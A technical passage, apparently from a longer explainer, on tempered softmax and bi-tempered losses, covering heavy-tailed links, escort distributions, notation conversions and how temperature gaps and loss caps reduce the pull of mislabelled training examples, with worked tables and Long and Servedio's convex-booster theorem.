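The JAX code that Google Research (2024) released for the method makes five updates by default. In this example, five updates give λ correctly to five decimal places. They are also ample for a thousand classes at t = 1.05 when one activation is 10 above the rest. But at t = 2, with a thousand classes and one activation 1,000 above the rest, they give the top class a probability of 0.145 instead of 0.032, and the probabilities add up to 1.14. The sum is therefore worth checking when combining a high tail temperature with many classes.

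For t below 1, the code finds λ by binary search. It tries the midpoint of a range, checks whether the probabilities add up to more or less than one, and keeps the half that contains the answer.

### Two classes at t = 2

With two classes and t = 2, the normaliser has a simple formula. Since only the gap a between the activations matters, set them to a/2 and −a/2. The condition becomes

1/(1 + λ − a/2) + 1/(1 + λ + a/2) = 1.

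Clearing the fractions gives 2(1 + λ) = (1 + λ)² − a²/4, so λ = √(1 + a²/4). The disfavoured class therefore has probability

1 / (1 + √(1 + a²/4) + a/2).

For a large gap, this is close to 1/a. The table compares it with the logistic link, the two robit links from Liu's analysis (one with ν = 7 and scale 1.5484, the other Cauchy), and a milder tempered softmax.

| Gap a | Logistic | Robit, ν = 7 | Tempered, t = 1.2 | Cauchy | Tempered, t = 2 |
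|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00017 | 0.0041 | 0.032 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000019 | 0.00032 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^(−44) | 3 × 10^(−11) | 0.00000024 | 0.0032 | 0.0099 |

The last two columns have the same tail exponent, 1, but the tempered probabilities are two to three times the Cauchy ones. Most of that difference comes from scale. At a gap of zero, the two-class tempered softmax has slope 1/2^(t+1), which is 1/4 for the logistic function (t = 1) and 1/8 at t = 2. The Cauchy slope is 1/π, or 0.32. Rescaling both links to match the logistic slope gives probabilities of 0.110 for the tempered softmax and 0.098 for Cauchy at a gap of 4, and 0.048 and 0.040 at a gap of 10.

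A model can learn this rescaling during training by enlarging its weights, so the two links differ less in practice than in the raw columns.

### Many classes need large gaps

The inverse of the tempered softmax shows how far apart the activations must be to produce given probabilities:

a_i − a_j = log_t(p_i) − log_t(p_j).

Suppose a model gives one class a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the rest. The table shows how far the top activation must be above the others.

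| Tail temperature | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 1.05 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 88.9 | 9,989 |
| 4 | 333 | 243,000 | 3.3 × 10^11 |

The gaps grow because every other class keeps a substantial probability, and the sum of these probabilities can exceed that of the top class. At t = 4 with ten classes, a top class whose activation is 100 above the others gets a probability of only 0.111, compared with 0.1 under a uniform distribution.

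Such a model can still classify accurately because exp_t is an increasing function, so the class with the highest activation still has the highest probability. But a high tail temperature affects much more than extreme examples. Amid and colleagues attribute part of its benefit to these more uniform probabilities, which let the network tolerate mislabelled examples near the decision boundary without bending the boundary to fit them.

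### The escort distribution

Training requires the derivative of the normaliser with respect to each activation. The derivative of exp_t is exp_t raised to the power t, so an activation's direct effect on its own class's probability is p_i^t. Since the probabilities must still add up to one, λ has to rise enough to offset this change. Differentiating the condition Σ exp_t(a_j − λ) = 1 with respect to a_i gives

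p_i^t − (Σ p_j^t) ∂λ/∂a_i = 0,

and therefore

∂λ/∂a_i = p_i^t / Σ p_j^t.

The right-hand side is the escort distribution of p, obtained by raising every probability to the power t and renormalising. At t = 1 it equals p, so the derivative of the softmax normaliser is the class probability. For t above 1, it is more concentrated than p on the likely classes. In the example with activations 2 and −2, the probabilities are 0.809 and 0.191, and the escort probabilities are 0.947 and 0.053.

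For two classes at t = 2, the escort probability of the disfavoured class falls as 1/a², while its ordinary probability falls as 1/a. At a gap of 10 the two values are 0.0097 and 0.090. Gradients through a tempered softmax contain both, because changing activation k changes the probability of class i at the rate

∂p_i/∂a_k = p_i^t × (1 if i = k, otherwise 0, minus the escort probability of class k).

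The Google Research code handles this correctly in its combined loss function, but its stand-alone tempered softmax passes back only the terms with i = k. With cross-entropy attached to that function, only the labelled class's activation gets a gradient. Someone who wants to test the heavy tail by itself can avoid this problem by using the combined loss with t1 = 1.

### The relationship to Student's t

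Tempered exponentials and Student's t distribution overlap in a way that is easy to misread. Applying exp_q to minus a squared error, −βx², gives a density called the q-Gaussian. For q between 1 and 3, as da Costa and Modenesi note, this is a rescaled Student's t density with

ν = (3 − q) / (q − 1)

degrees of freedom. The Cauchy density has q = 2, and the t density with ν = 7 has q = 1.25.

The tempered softmax uses the same function differently. It applies exp_t to an activation, not to a squared error, and the result is a class probability. The robit model starts from a density and adds up the area under it to get a class probability. At t = 2, the favoured class in a tempered softmax has probability

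1/2 + a / (4 + 2√(a² + 4)),

whereas the Cauchy link gives 1/2 + arctan(a)/π. Both are cumulative distribution functions of some symmetric error, so a two-class tempered softmax also has an interpretation in terms of hidden errors. Those errors just don't follow a t distribution.

A tempered softmax has tail exponent 1/(t − 1) and a robit link has tail exponent ν, so their tails fall at the same rate when t = 1 + 1/ν. For ν = 7, the matching t is 1.14, while the q-Gaussian index is 1.25. The two indices are equal only at ν = 1, where both are 2.

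### Converting between papers

Papers use different letters for the family's parameter, and in some of them it runs in the opposite direction. In Tsallis's original paper, q above 1 gives a cut-off and q below 1 gives a power law, the reverse of the convention for t. This is because q is the index of the entropy and t is the index of the exponential. Maximising a Tsallis entropy with index q under an ordinary average-energy constraint gives probabilities based on exp_t with t = 2 − q. Later physicists computed the average energy with escort probabilities instead, which gives t = q.

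| Convention | Value in terms of t | Ordinary softmax | Sparse | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amid and colleagues, t | t | 1 | below 1 | above 1 |
| da Costa and Modenesi, index of exp_q | q = t | 1 | below 1 | above 1 |
| Tsallis, index of the entropy | q = 2 − t | 1 | above 1 | below 1 |
| Entmax, α | α = 2 − t | 1 | above 1 | below 1 |
| Naudts, κ | κ = 1 − t | 0 | above 0 | below 0 |

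Sparsemax therefore has t = 0 and α = 2, while t = 2 gives a heavy-tailed link. Da Costa and Modenesi use q for both indices. Their formula for sparse policies in reinforcement learning sets q = 2 in exp_q, which has a heavy tail under their definition, but a sparse policy needs exp_(2−q).

Converting the index may not be enough, because the scaling of the activations also differs between papers. Naudts's exponential divides its input by 1 + κ, or 2 − t in the notation of Amid and colleagues. Da Costa and Modenesi point out that entmax papers use the Tsallis entropy divided by α. With the undivided entropy, the same optimisation divides the activations by α before applying entmax, which at α = 2 halves every gap between them.

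*Boosting with Tempered Exponential Measures*, by Nock, Amid and Warmuth, uses a similar name for weights that are normalised differently. A power of the weights sums to one, rather than the weights themselves, so they are not tempered softmax probabilities, even when t is the same.

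## Why does a wrong label pull less, and is it the tail or the loss that does it?

The effect of a wrong label depends on how the tempered softmax, which produces the probabilities, combines with the training loss. Researchers have paired the tempered softmax with three losses. All three depend on p_c, the probability that the model gives the recorded label c, and reduce to −log p_c when the loss temperature t1 is 1.

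### Three losses for one link

t-logistic regression changes only the link. Ding and Vishwanathan (2010), in *t-logistic regression*, use a tail temperature t2 above 1 and keep the ordinary loss, −log p_c. The result is not convex in the activations, and they credit the method's tolerance of wrong labels to "the nature of the loss function".

*Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* also replaces the logarithm:

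−log_t1(p_c) = (1 − p_c^(1−t1)) / (1 − t1).

This version of the loss, the Tsallis loss, can't exceed 1/(1 − t1) when t1 is below 1, however improbable the label. The cap is 1.25 at t1 = 0.2, 2 at t1 = 0.5 and 10 at t1 = 0.9.

With t2 = 1, the link is the ordinary softmax and the Tsallis loss becomes generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018. It is usually written (1 − p_c^q)/q, where q = 1 − t1. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals 1 − p_c at q = 1. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) studies the α-loss, which is the same function with α = 1/t1. da Costa and Modenesi place generalised cross-entropy and the two-temperature losses in one family. The tempered logarithm limits the penalty for confident mistakes only when its index is below 1, not whenever the index differs from 1, as they state. Above 1, the penalty grows faster than the ordinary logarithm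 as p_c falls.

The third loss is the bi-tempered loss of Amid and colleagues, which they build from a Bregman divergence. Take a strictly convex function F and draw the tangent plane that touches it at the predicted probabilities p. The Bregman divergence from the label vector y to p is the height of F above that plane at y:

F(y) − F(p) − (y − p)·∇F(p).

It is zero when p equals y and positive otherwise. Half the squared length of y, used as F, gives half the squared distance between y and p. Negative entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single recorded label is cross-entropy. Amid and colleagues choose the F whose gradient is log_t1, which includes both of these cases, at t1 = 0 and t1 = 1. When y has a 1 for the recorded label and zeros elsewhere, the divergence is

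−log_t1(p_c) − (1 − Σ p_i^(2−t1)) / (2 − t1).

The first term is the Tsallis loss, which is proper only when t1 = 1. The second term makes the full loss proper. The loss is again capped at 1/(1 − t1), which it approaches when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class. With t2 = 1, this is the β-divergence loss that Hayashi and Eguchi studied, with β = 1 − t1.

| Loss | t1 | t2 | Tail of the link | Loss for a very improbable label |
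|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | 1 | 1 | Exponential | Unbounded |
| t-logistic | 1 | above 1 | Power law | Unbounded |
| Generalised cross-entropy | below 1 | 1 | Exponential | Capped |
| Tsallis or bi-tempered, both temperatures changed | below 1 | above 1 | Power law | Capped |

### How much each label counts

The gradient of the Tsallis loss is a product of two slopes. One is the rate at which the loss changes with the label's probability, which is −p_c^(−t1). The other is the rate at which that probability changes with the activation of class k. For the tempered softmax, this is p_c^t2 times a bracket containing the escort distribution. Multiplying the slopes gives

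gradient for a_k = −p_c^(t2−t1) × (1 if k = c, otherwise 0, minus the escort probability of class k).

For the labelled class, the bracket is close to 0 when the model gives the label a high probability and close to 1 when it gives the label a very low probability. On its own, the bracket would let a badly fitted label pull at full strength, as happens in logistic regression. The factor in front, which is the label's probability raised to the temperature gap, t2 − t1, reduces that pull.

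With a gap of 1, a label with probability 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. With a gap of 0.15, which Amid and colleagues used on ImageNet, it counts half as much. If t1 is larger than t2, the gap is negative and improbable labels count more than they do in logistic regression.

The bi-tempered gradient weights each class's residual p_j − y_j separately, by p_j^(t2−t1), but the label enters the loss only through −log_t1(p_c). A wrong label's effect therefore has exactly the same weight as in the Tsallis loss. The second term of the loss depends only on the predicted probabilities. When t1 is below 1, this term adds a pull towards more even probabilities on every example, whether the label is right or wrong.

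### A heavy tail with a matching loss

If t1 and t2 are equal, the gap is zero, the weight is 1 for every example, and no label is discounted. This holds for any common temperature. At t1 = t2 = t, the logarithm in the Tsallis loss undoes the exponential in the link:

−log_t(exp_t(a_c − λ)) = λ − a_c.

The loss, λ − a_c, is convex in the activations because the normaliser λ is convex and a_c is linear. For t = 2 and two classes, the loss at margin m is √(1 + m²/4) − m/2. At a margin of −10 this is 10.1, compared with 10.0 for logistic loss, even though the heavy-tailed model gives the label a probability of 0.09 and the logistic model gives it 0.000045.

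The bi-tempered loss behaves in the same way. With equal temperatures its gradient for class k is p_k − y_k, the same expression as for softmax with cross-entropy. Amid and colleagues call such a pair a matching loss. As the activation of the labelled class rises, so does its probability, and the slope of the loss rises with it, which makes the loss convex in that activation. (For t below 1, where the link can produce exact zeros, convexity holds only over part of the range of activations.)

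A heavy tail weakens a wrong label's pull only if the loss doesn't cancel the effect. Far from the boundary, a heavy-tailed link is flat, so a change in activation barely alters the label's probability relative to its current size. Under the ordinary logarithm, this flatness reduces the gradient, but a matching logarithm is steeper at small probabilities by exactly the amount needed to restore it. Wrong labels therefore pull less only when the link's t2 is greater than the loss's t1. Changing either one can create this mismatch, as t-logistic regression does by raising only t2 and generalised cross-entropy does by lowering only t1.

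A mismatch between t1 and t2 makes the loss non-convex. With a convex loss, a linear model has no local minima to get stuck in. Amid and colleagues note in their slides on the bi-tempered loss that Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed in 1995 that squared error on a logistic output can produce exponentially many local minima. That is a mismatched pair, with t1 = 0 and t2 = 1. However, a deep network is not convex in its lower layers whatever the loss, so a convex last layer guarantees less than it would in a linear model. Ding and Vishwanathan also report that t-logistic regression, unlike other methods with non-convex losses, depends little on its starting values. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* reports the same for its own method.

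### A worked case: t1 = 1, t2 = 2

With two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin is p_c^(t2−t1) times the escort probability of the other class. The table lists this size for logistic loss, a heavy tail with the matching Tsallis loss, and t-logistic regression with the same tail.

| Margin | Logistic (t1 = 1, t2 = 1) | Heavy tail, matching loss (2, 2) | t-logistic (1, 2) |
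|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.000045 | 0.0097 | 0.0088 |
| +5 | 0.0067 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.990 | 0.089 |
| −20 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.047 |

The obvious spam message that a clerk recorded as legitimate has a margin of −10. Under the heavy-tailed link, its recorded label has probability 0.090, and the escort probability of spam is 0.990. With the matching loss, the message's pull is 0.990, almost as strong as under logistic loss. The ordinary logarithm multiplies this pull by the weight of 0.090, reducing it to 0.089, about an eleventh of the logistic value.

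Part of that reduction is only a difference in scale. At a margin of zero, the gradient is 0.25 under t-logistic loss and 0.5 under logistic loss, so every example near the boundary also pulls half as hard, and doubling the learning rate would compensate for that. Compared with an example on the boundary, the mislabelled message pulls twice as hard under logistic loss and 0.36 times as hard under t-logistic loss, so the reduction after correcting for scale is a factor of about 5.6.

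The gradient for t-logistic regression is largest at a margin of about −0.86, where it reaches 0.277, and declines as the margin falls further. A mislabelled example just beyond the boundary therefore pulls harder than one far beyond it. Under logistic loss, the pull keeps rising as the margin falls.

The top rows of the table show that t-logistic loss also gives well-fitted correct labels more influence. A correctly labelled message at a margin of +10 has a gradient of 0.0088, nearly 200 times its gradient under logistic loss. One wrong label at −10 therefore offsets only about ten correct ones at +10, compared with about 22,000 under logistic loss. The tail causes most of this difference, since the matching loss in the middle column also gives well-fitted examples a non-negligible gradient. The heavy-tailed link assigns them a probability of only 0.91, so a larger margin would still reduce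 their loss.

This continued pull from correct labels can be enough to resist noise even when wrong labels keep their full pull. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) proposes the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, whose slope is the same at every margin, so a wrong label pulls as hard as a right one. If every label flips with the same probability ρ, the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, and the total pull shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size without changing direction.

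The same work compares this loss with t-logistic regression at t2 = 2 and with the hinge loss, on an artificial problem that Long and Servedio designed to make convex losses fail. The inputs take only three values, all in the same class, and a linear classifier can classify all of them correctly. Each trial used 800 training examples with some labels flipped, and the table shows the average test error over 125 trials.

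| Labels flipped | Hinge | t-logistic, t2 = 2 | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

t-logistic regression resisted flips that already harmed the hinge loss, but only up to a point. The unhinged loss is itself convex. It escapes the difficulty because it keeps falling as the margin grows, without levelling off as the hinge and logistic losses do.

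### A vanishing pull is not a capped loss

The loss in t-logistic regression still has no upper limit. At t2 = 2, a wrong label has a loss of 2.4 at a margin of −10, 4.6 at −100 and 6.9 at −1,000. Each tenfold increase in distance adds about 2.3 to the loss, even though the label's pull shrinks toward zero.

A general formula shows where the cap begins. For t2 above 1 and a large negative margin, the label's probability is approximately ((t2 − 1)|m|)^(−1/(t2−1)). Raising this to the temperature gap gives the approximate size of the gradient:

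((t2 − 1)|m|)^(−(t2−t1)/(t2−1)).

The exponent on |m| determines how the loss behaves, because the loss is the area under the gradient.

| Loss temperature | Gradient far from the boundary | Loss far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| t1 = t2 | Constant | Grows in proportion to the margin |
| t1 between 1 and t2 | Falls more slowly than 1/\|m\| | Grows as a power of the margin below 1 |
| t1 = 1 | Falls as 1/\|m\| | Grows as a logarithm |
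| t1 below 1 | Falls faster than 1/\|m\| | Approaches the cap |

The distinction between the tail and the loss matters most in linear models. For t-logistic regression, as for robit regression, Liu's measure of influence (the margin gradient times the size of the margin) tends to the link's tail exponent as the margin goes to −∞. With t1 below 1 in the Tsallis loss, it falls to zero. At t2 = 2, lowering t1 from 1 to 0.5 reduces this influence from 0.89 to 0.27 at a margin of −10, and from 0.99 to 0.10 at −100.

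Experiments can't easily separate the effect of the cap from that of the gap between t1 and t2. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* compares its method with t-logistic regression at the same tail temperature, t2 = 1.6, and credits its advantage partly to the cap. Because the tail is the same in both, any difference must come from the loss. But lowering t1 from 1 to 0.6 both caps the loss at 2.5 and widens the gap from 0.6 to 1, so improbable labels would count for less even where the loss is far below the cap. Comparing t1 = 0.6, t2 = 1.6 with t1 = 1, t2 = 2 would hold the gap at 1 but change the tail.

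A high cap may also have little effect on the outcome. The ImageNet setting, t1 = 0.9, caps the loss at 10, which ordinary cross-entropy doesn't reach until the label's probability falls to 0.000045. The gap, by contrast, affects labels at every probability.

### The weight falls on unlearned examples too

A label can have a low probability because it is wrong or because the model hasn't learned the example yet. At the start of training, a network typically gives each of K classes a probability near 1/K, so every label, correct or not, has a weight of about K^(−(t2−t1)).

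*Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) gives the initial weight for generalised cross-entropy with a vocabulary of 2,731 signs as about 0.45 at q = 0.1, 0.04 at q = 0.4 and 0.004 at q = 0.7. With one of the networks tested, q = 0.7 did worse than cross-entropy when the labels were clean or nearly so, and better when 20% of them were wrong. Discounting strong enough to help with noisy labels can thus hold back learning when few labels are wrong.

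The same calculation applies to the temperatures that Amid and colleagues chose for the bi-tempered loss.

| Dataset | Classes | t1, t2 | Temperature gap | Cap on the loss | Weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.5, 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.0003 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.9, 1.05 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.35 |

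The datasets with more classes have much smaller gaps. With 1,000 classes, a gap of 3.5 would make the initial weight about 3 × 10^(−11). A weight that is equally small for every example acts like a low learning rate. An optimiser that adapts its steps to the size of recent gradients, such as the AdaDelta optimiser Amid and colleagues used for the digits, can partly compensate. The harder problem comes later in training, when the model has learned the easy examples and gives the correct labels of difficult ones the same low weight as wrong labels.

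### The demonstration in two dimensions

Amid and colleagues argue that the two temperatures protect against different wrong labels. The heavy tail reduces the effect of those near the decision boundary, they say, and the cap reduces the effect of those far from it. They illustrate this with the disc of points inside a ring. On each of four versions of the data, they train a network with layers of 10 and 5 units, once with logistic loss and once with the bi-tempered loss.

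| Labels | t1, t2 | What the setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, 4 | Tail and cap |
| Flipped at random among points near the boundary | 1, 4 | Tail only |
| Flipped at random on the outer side of the ring and near the centre of the disc | 0.2, 1 | Cap only |
| Flipped at random anywhere | 0.2, 4 | Tail and cap |

Both losses find a good boundary on the clean data. On each noisy version, logistic loss distorts the boundary, while the bi-tempered loss largely preserves it. When labels are flipped anywhere in the data, Amid and Anil describe the recovered boundary as almost identical to the one from clean data. For flips near the boundary, they explain that a heavy-tailed link gives the wrong label a reasonably high probability, so the loss stays small without the boundary moving. For distant flips, they point out that each wrong label can add only a finite loss.

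The evidence is pictures of the boundaries, with no error rates. The gradient provides a separate check on the explanation. The next table shows an example's pull under each setting of the two-class bi-tempered loss, as a multiple of the pull of an example on the boundary.

| Margin | Logistic (1, 1) | Tail only (1, 4) | Cap only (0.2, 1) | Tail and cap (0.2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 0.00000006 | 0.18 |
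| +2 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| −10 | 2.00 | 0.46 | 0.0013 | 0.41 |
| −20 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.0000004 | 0.20 |

For distant flips, the calculation supports using t1 = 0.2 with an ordinary softmax, because a wrong label at −10 then has almost no pull. This depends on the light tail as well as on the loss. Under softmax, the label's probability falls exponentially with distance, and its weight falls too. When t2 rises to 4 and t1 stays at 0.2, the same label is far more probable and its relative pull rises to 0.41, so the heavy tail undoes much of the effect of lowering t1.

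The tail-only setting also reduces the pull of distant flipped labels. At −10 the pull is 0.46, less than a quarter of the logistic value, and adding the cap lowers it only to 0.41. The two columns with t2 = 4 are so similar over this range that t1 can explain little of their difference from logistic loss.

The account is more accurate near the boundary, but there the heavy tail works by making correctly labelled points pull harder, not simply by discounting wrong ones. A flipped point at −2 pulls almost as hard as a point on the boundary under every bi-tempered setting. A correctly labelled point at +2 has a relative pull of 0.78 with the heavy tail, 0.24 with logistic loss and 0.11 with the cap alone. One wrong label at −2 therefore offsets about 1.3 correct ones at +2 under the heavy-tailed link, compared with 7.4 under softmax, with or without the cap.

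That last equality holds because, with two classes, any proper loss makes the pulls of the two possible labels at a given input inversely proportional to their predicted probabilities. The pulls must have this ratio to cancel when the predictions are correct. The ratio of a wrong label's pull to a right label's pull at the same distance from the boundary therefore depends only on the link, and lowering t1 in the bi-tempered loss can't change it.

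How much the heavy tail helps near the boundary depends on how large the activations become. If a network with t2 = 4 enlarged its activations enough to reach the same probabilities as a softmax network, one wrong label would offset as many correct ones as it does with softmax. The heavy tail protects the boundary only to the extent that limited training or a penalty on large weights keeps the activations smaller than that.

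Larger activations also reduce the difference between the two kinds of flip, because they turn small negative margins into large ones, where the capped loss has almost no gradient under softmax. The cap may therefore help against flips near the boundary too, if the network has not already changed its boundary to fit them.

The demonstration can't settle these questions because it pairs each remedy only with the noise it is meant to treat, and omits the cap alone on nearby flips and the tail alone on distant ones. The tail-only setting also doesn't isolate the tail in the sense of the derivation, because t1 = 1 and t2 = 4 give a temperature gap of 3, much larger than the 0.8 of the cap-only setting. To test a heavy tail without discounting improbable labels, the network would need the matching loss, with both temperatures at 4. Amid and Anil released an interactive version in which users can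 set the temperatures, so at least the two swapped pairings would be easy to try.

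## Which kinds of label noise can these models withstand, and what is proved?

Whether the model learns the right boundary depends on how strongly wrong labels influence training, where those labels fall, how flexible the model is and how much data it has.

### The noise that a heavy tail assumes

Suppose the clerk who labels the mail hits the wrong key on a fraction r of messages, whatever they contain. If a message is truly spam with probability p, its recorded label is spam with probability

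p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r.

As a message becomes more obviously legitimate, p falls towards zero and this noisy posterior levels off at r. A power law keeps falling towards zero, so a heavy-tailed link only approximates random flips. The table gives the probability of the disfavoured label when the clean labels follow a logistic model.

| Gap between activations | Logistic, no flips | Logistic, 5% flipped | Cauchy link |
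|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^(−44) | 0.050 | 0.0032 |

The Cauchy link matches a 5% flip rate well up to a gap of about 6, then increasingly underestimates it. A model can reduce the mismatch by keeping its weights small, so that few gaps exceed 6. A flatter tail also helps. When the gap grows tenfold, the probability falls by a factor of 10 under the Cauchy link but only about 2.2 under a tempered softmax with t2 = 4.

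A heavy tail better describes noise that becomes rarer with distance from the boundary. If the side of the boundary fully determines the true class, the Cauchy link implies a flip rate of 25% at a distance of 1, 6% at 5, 3% at 10 and 0.3% at 100. This is a kind of boundary-consistent noise, which is plausible for annotators who mostly err on ambiguous items. But such noise could also decline exponentially with distance, in which case the ordinary logistic link already describes it.

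### Models that state the noise explicitly

The statistician John Copas proposed a binary regression model with an explicit flip rate in 1988. The University of Edinburgh notes build an equivalent one by supposing that, with probability ε, a fair coin replaces the label. If σ is the logistic probability of the recorded label, the model's probability becomes (1 − ε)σ + ε/2, which is the noisy posterior above with r = ε/2. Its gradient is the logistic gradient multiplied by

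1 / (1 + ε / (2(1 − ε)σ)).

This factor is close to 1 when σ is much larger than ε and close to 0 when σ is much smaller. Because the probability never falls below r, the ordinary log loss can't exceed −log r, which is 4.6 at a flip rate of 1%. A floor in the link therefore caps the loss without changing the logarithm, which a power-law tail can't do. However, according to the notes, the loss is then no longer convex.

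*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) gives each training example i its own adjustment γ_i instead of using a single flip rate for all examples. The model adds γ_i to the example's score before applying the logistic function, and a penalty of λ|γ_i| keeps most of the adjustments at exactly zero. If an example's gradient would exceed λ, the best adjustment moves the example along the logistic curve until the gradient equals λ, so no badly fitted example has a larger gradient, however far away it is. The loss stays convex with these adjustments.

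The next table compares the pull on the margin under these models, with λ = 0.1, the value Tibshirani chose for a text-labelling task.

| Margin | Logistic | 1% flip rate | Shift, λ = 0.1 | Cauchy link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.0044 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
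| −20 | 1.00 | 0.0000002 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The flip-rate model leaves moderate disagreements almost untouched and then drops extreme ones entirely. The Cauchy link starts discounting earlier and never finishes.

In Tibshirani's simulations, flipping 30% of the labels in one class reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 96.6% to 80.4%. Adding shift parameters raised it to 84.2% and did not reduce accuracy on clean data. Nonzero shifts also indicate which labels are suspect. In a set of 62 tissue samples, nine of which had labels that biologists doubted, the model gave nonzero shifts to seven samples, all among those nine.

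Noise can also depend on the input through a hidden quantity. In Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour (2023), in *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise*, a neural network predicts both the activations and the variance of Gaussian noise added to them. The label, slightly smoothed to keep its activation finite, acts as a noisy measurement y of the predicted activation μ. With two classes, each example contributes

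½ [(y − μ)² / s² + log s²]

to the loss, where s² is the predicted variance. The best variance for one example is (y − μ)², which leaves a gradient of size 1/|y − μ|. That is the same rate of decline as under the Cauchy link. But the network has to predict s² from the input, so it can discount a label only if something about the input marks it as unreliable. A minimum variance stops well-fitted examples from gaining unlimited influence.

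After training, Englesson and colleagues discard the noise and predict from μ alone. Tibshirani likewise discards the shifts. A robit link or a tempered softmax has no separate component to discard, because the tail is part of the prediction.

### Random flips and convex losses

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves the best-known negative result about label noise. Boosting combines simple classifiers by weighted vote, so the combined classifier is a linear model whose features are the simple classifiers' outputs. The theorem covers any loss φ(m) of the margin m that is convex, has a continuous slope, never increases as m grows, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large m. Examples include logistic loss and the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, the first popular boosting algorithm.

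For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, Long and Servedio construct four examples that a linear model can classify perfectly. When labels flip at that rate, the weights with the lowest expected loss misclassify two of the four.

All four examples are positive, and the classifier predicts the sign of w1·x1 + w2·x2, with no intercept. One example, at (1, 0), has a large margin. Two identical "penalizers" lie at (γ, −γ), and a "puller" lies at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number that depends on the loss and the flip rate. The weights (1, 0) classify all four examples correctly.

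This example uses logistic loss, 10% label flips and γ = 0.02. The ideal prediction is 0.9 for every example, since nine labels in ten are positive. The expected loss is lowest at weights of about 2.45 and 9.27.

| Example | Position | Score | Predicted probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 2.45 | 0.921 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | −0.14 | 0.466 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.98 | 0.726 |

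The large-margin example keeps w1 small because one in ten of its labels is wrongly negative, and increasing w1 increases the loss on those labels. But at w1 = 2.45, the first feature adds only 0.05 to the scores of the other three examples, far less than the 2.2 needed for a prediction of 0.9. Raising w2 fits the puller and lowers the total loss, because the puller has five times as much of the second feature as each penalizer and so outweighs both of them. As a result, both penalizers are misclassified. For logistic loss at this flip rate, this failure occurs whenever γ is below about 0.057.

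Long and Servedio prove that neither stopping training early nor setting a limit in advance on the sum of the absolute weights helps. They also tested a larger version with 4,000 examples, 21 binary features and 10% of the labels flipped. A plain majority vote over the features would classify every example correctly before the flips, but three convex boosting algorithms had average training errors of 27% to 33%.

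The theorem also covers the shift-parameter model, because setting each γ_i to its best value leaves a convex loss of the margin with every listed property. Limiting the influence of each wrong label to 0.1 does not protect the model when the same limit applies to the correct labels of badly fitted examples.

### Which heavy-tailed losses escape

A heavy tail alone does not exempt a model from Long and Servedio's theorem. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* proves that its binary loss is convex when t1 ≥ 1 and t1 ≥ t2. With t1 = t2 = 2, for example, the loss is √(1 + m²/4) − m/2, which meets every condition of the theorem despite the power-law tail.

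Robit regression, t-logistic regression and the two-temperature losses with t1 below t2 are not convex, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they are not necessarily immune to label noise. The same four examples, again with 10% flips, show the effect of each change.

With a Cauchy link and the ordinary logarithm, the weights with the lowest expected loss at γ = 0.02 classify all four examples correctly. The first weight can grow to about 150, enough to fit the three small examples, because the wrong labels on the large-margin example then add a loss of only about 0.6 on average. But this loss grows with the logarithm of the weight, and a smaller γ requires a larger weight. At γ = 0.00001, a boundary that misclassifies the penalizers has the lower loss again.

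Capping the loss removes this dependence on γ. In the Tsallis loss with t1 = 0.5, the wrong labels on the large-margin example add at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the loss, however large the weight becomes. Misclassifying any example adds more than that, so the weights that minimize the loss classify all four examples correctly at every γ, with either a softmax or a heavy-tailed link. On this problem the cap gives the stronger protection, as long as training finds the lowest point of a non-convex loss.

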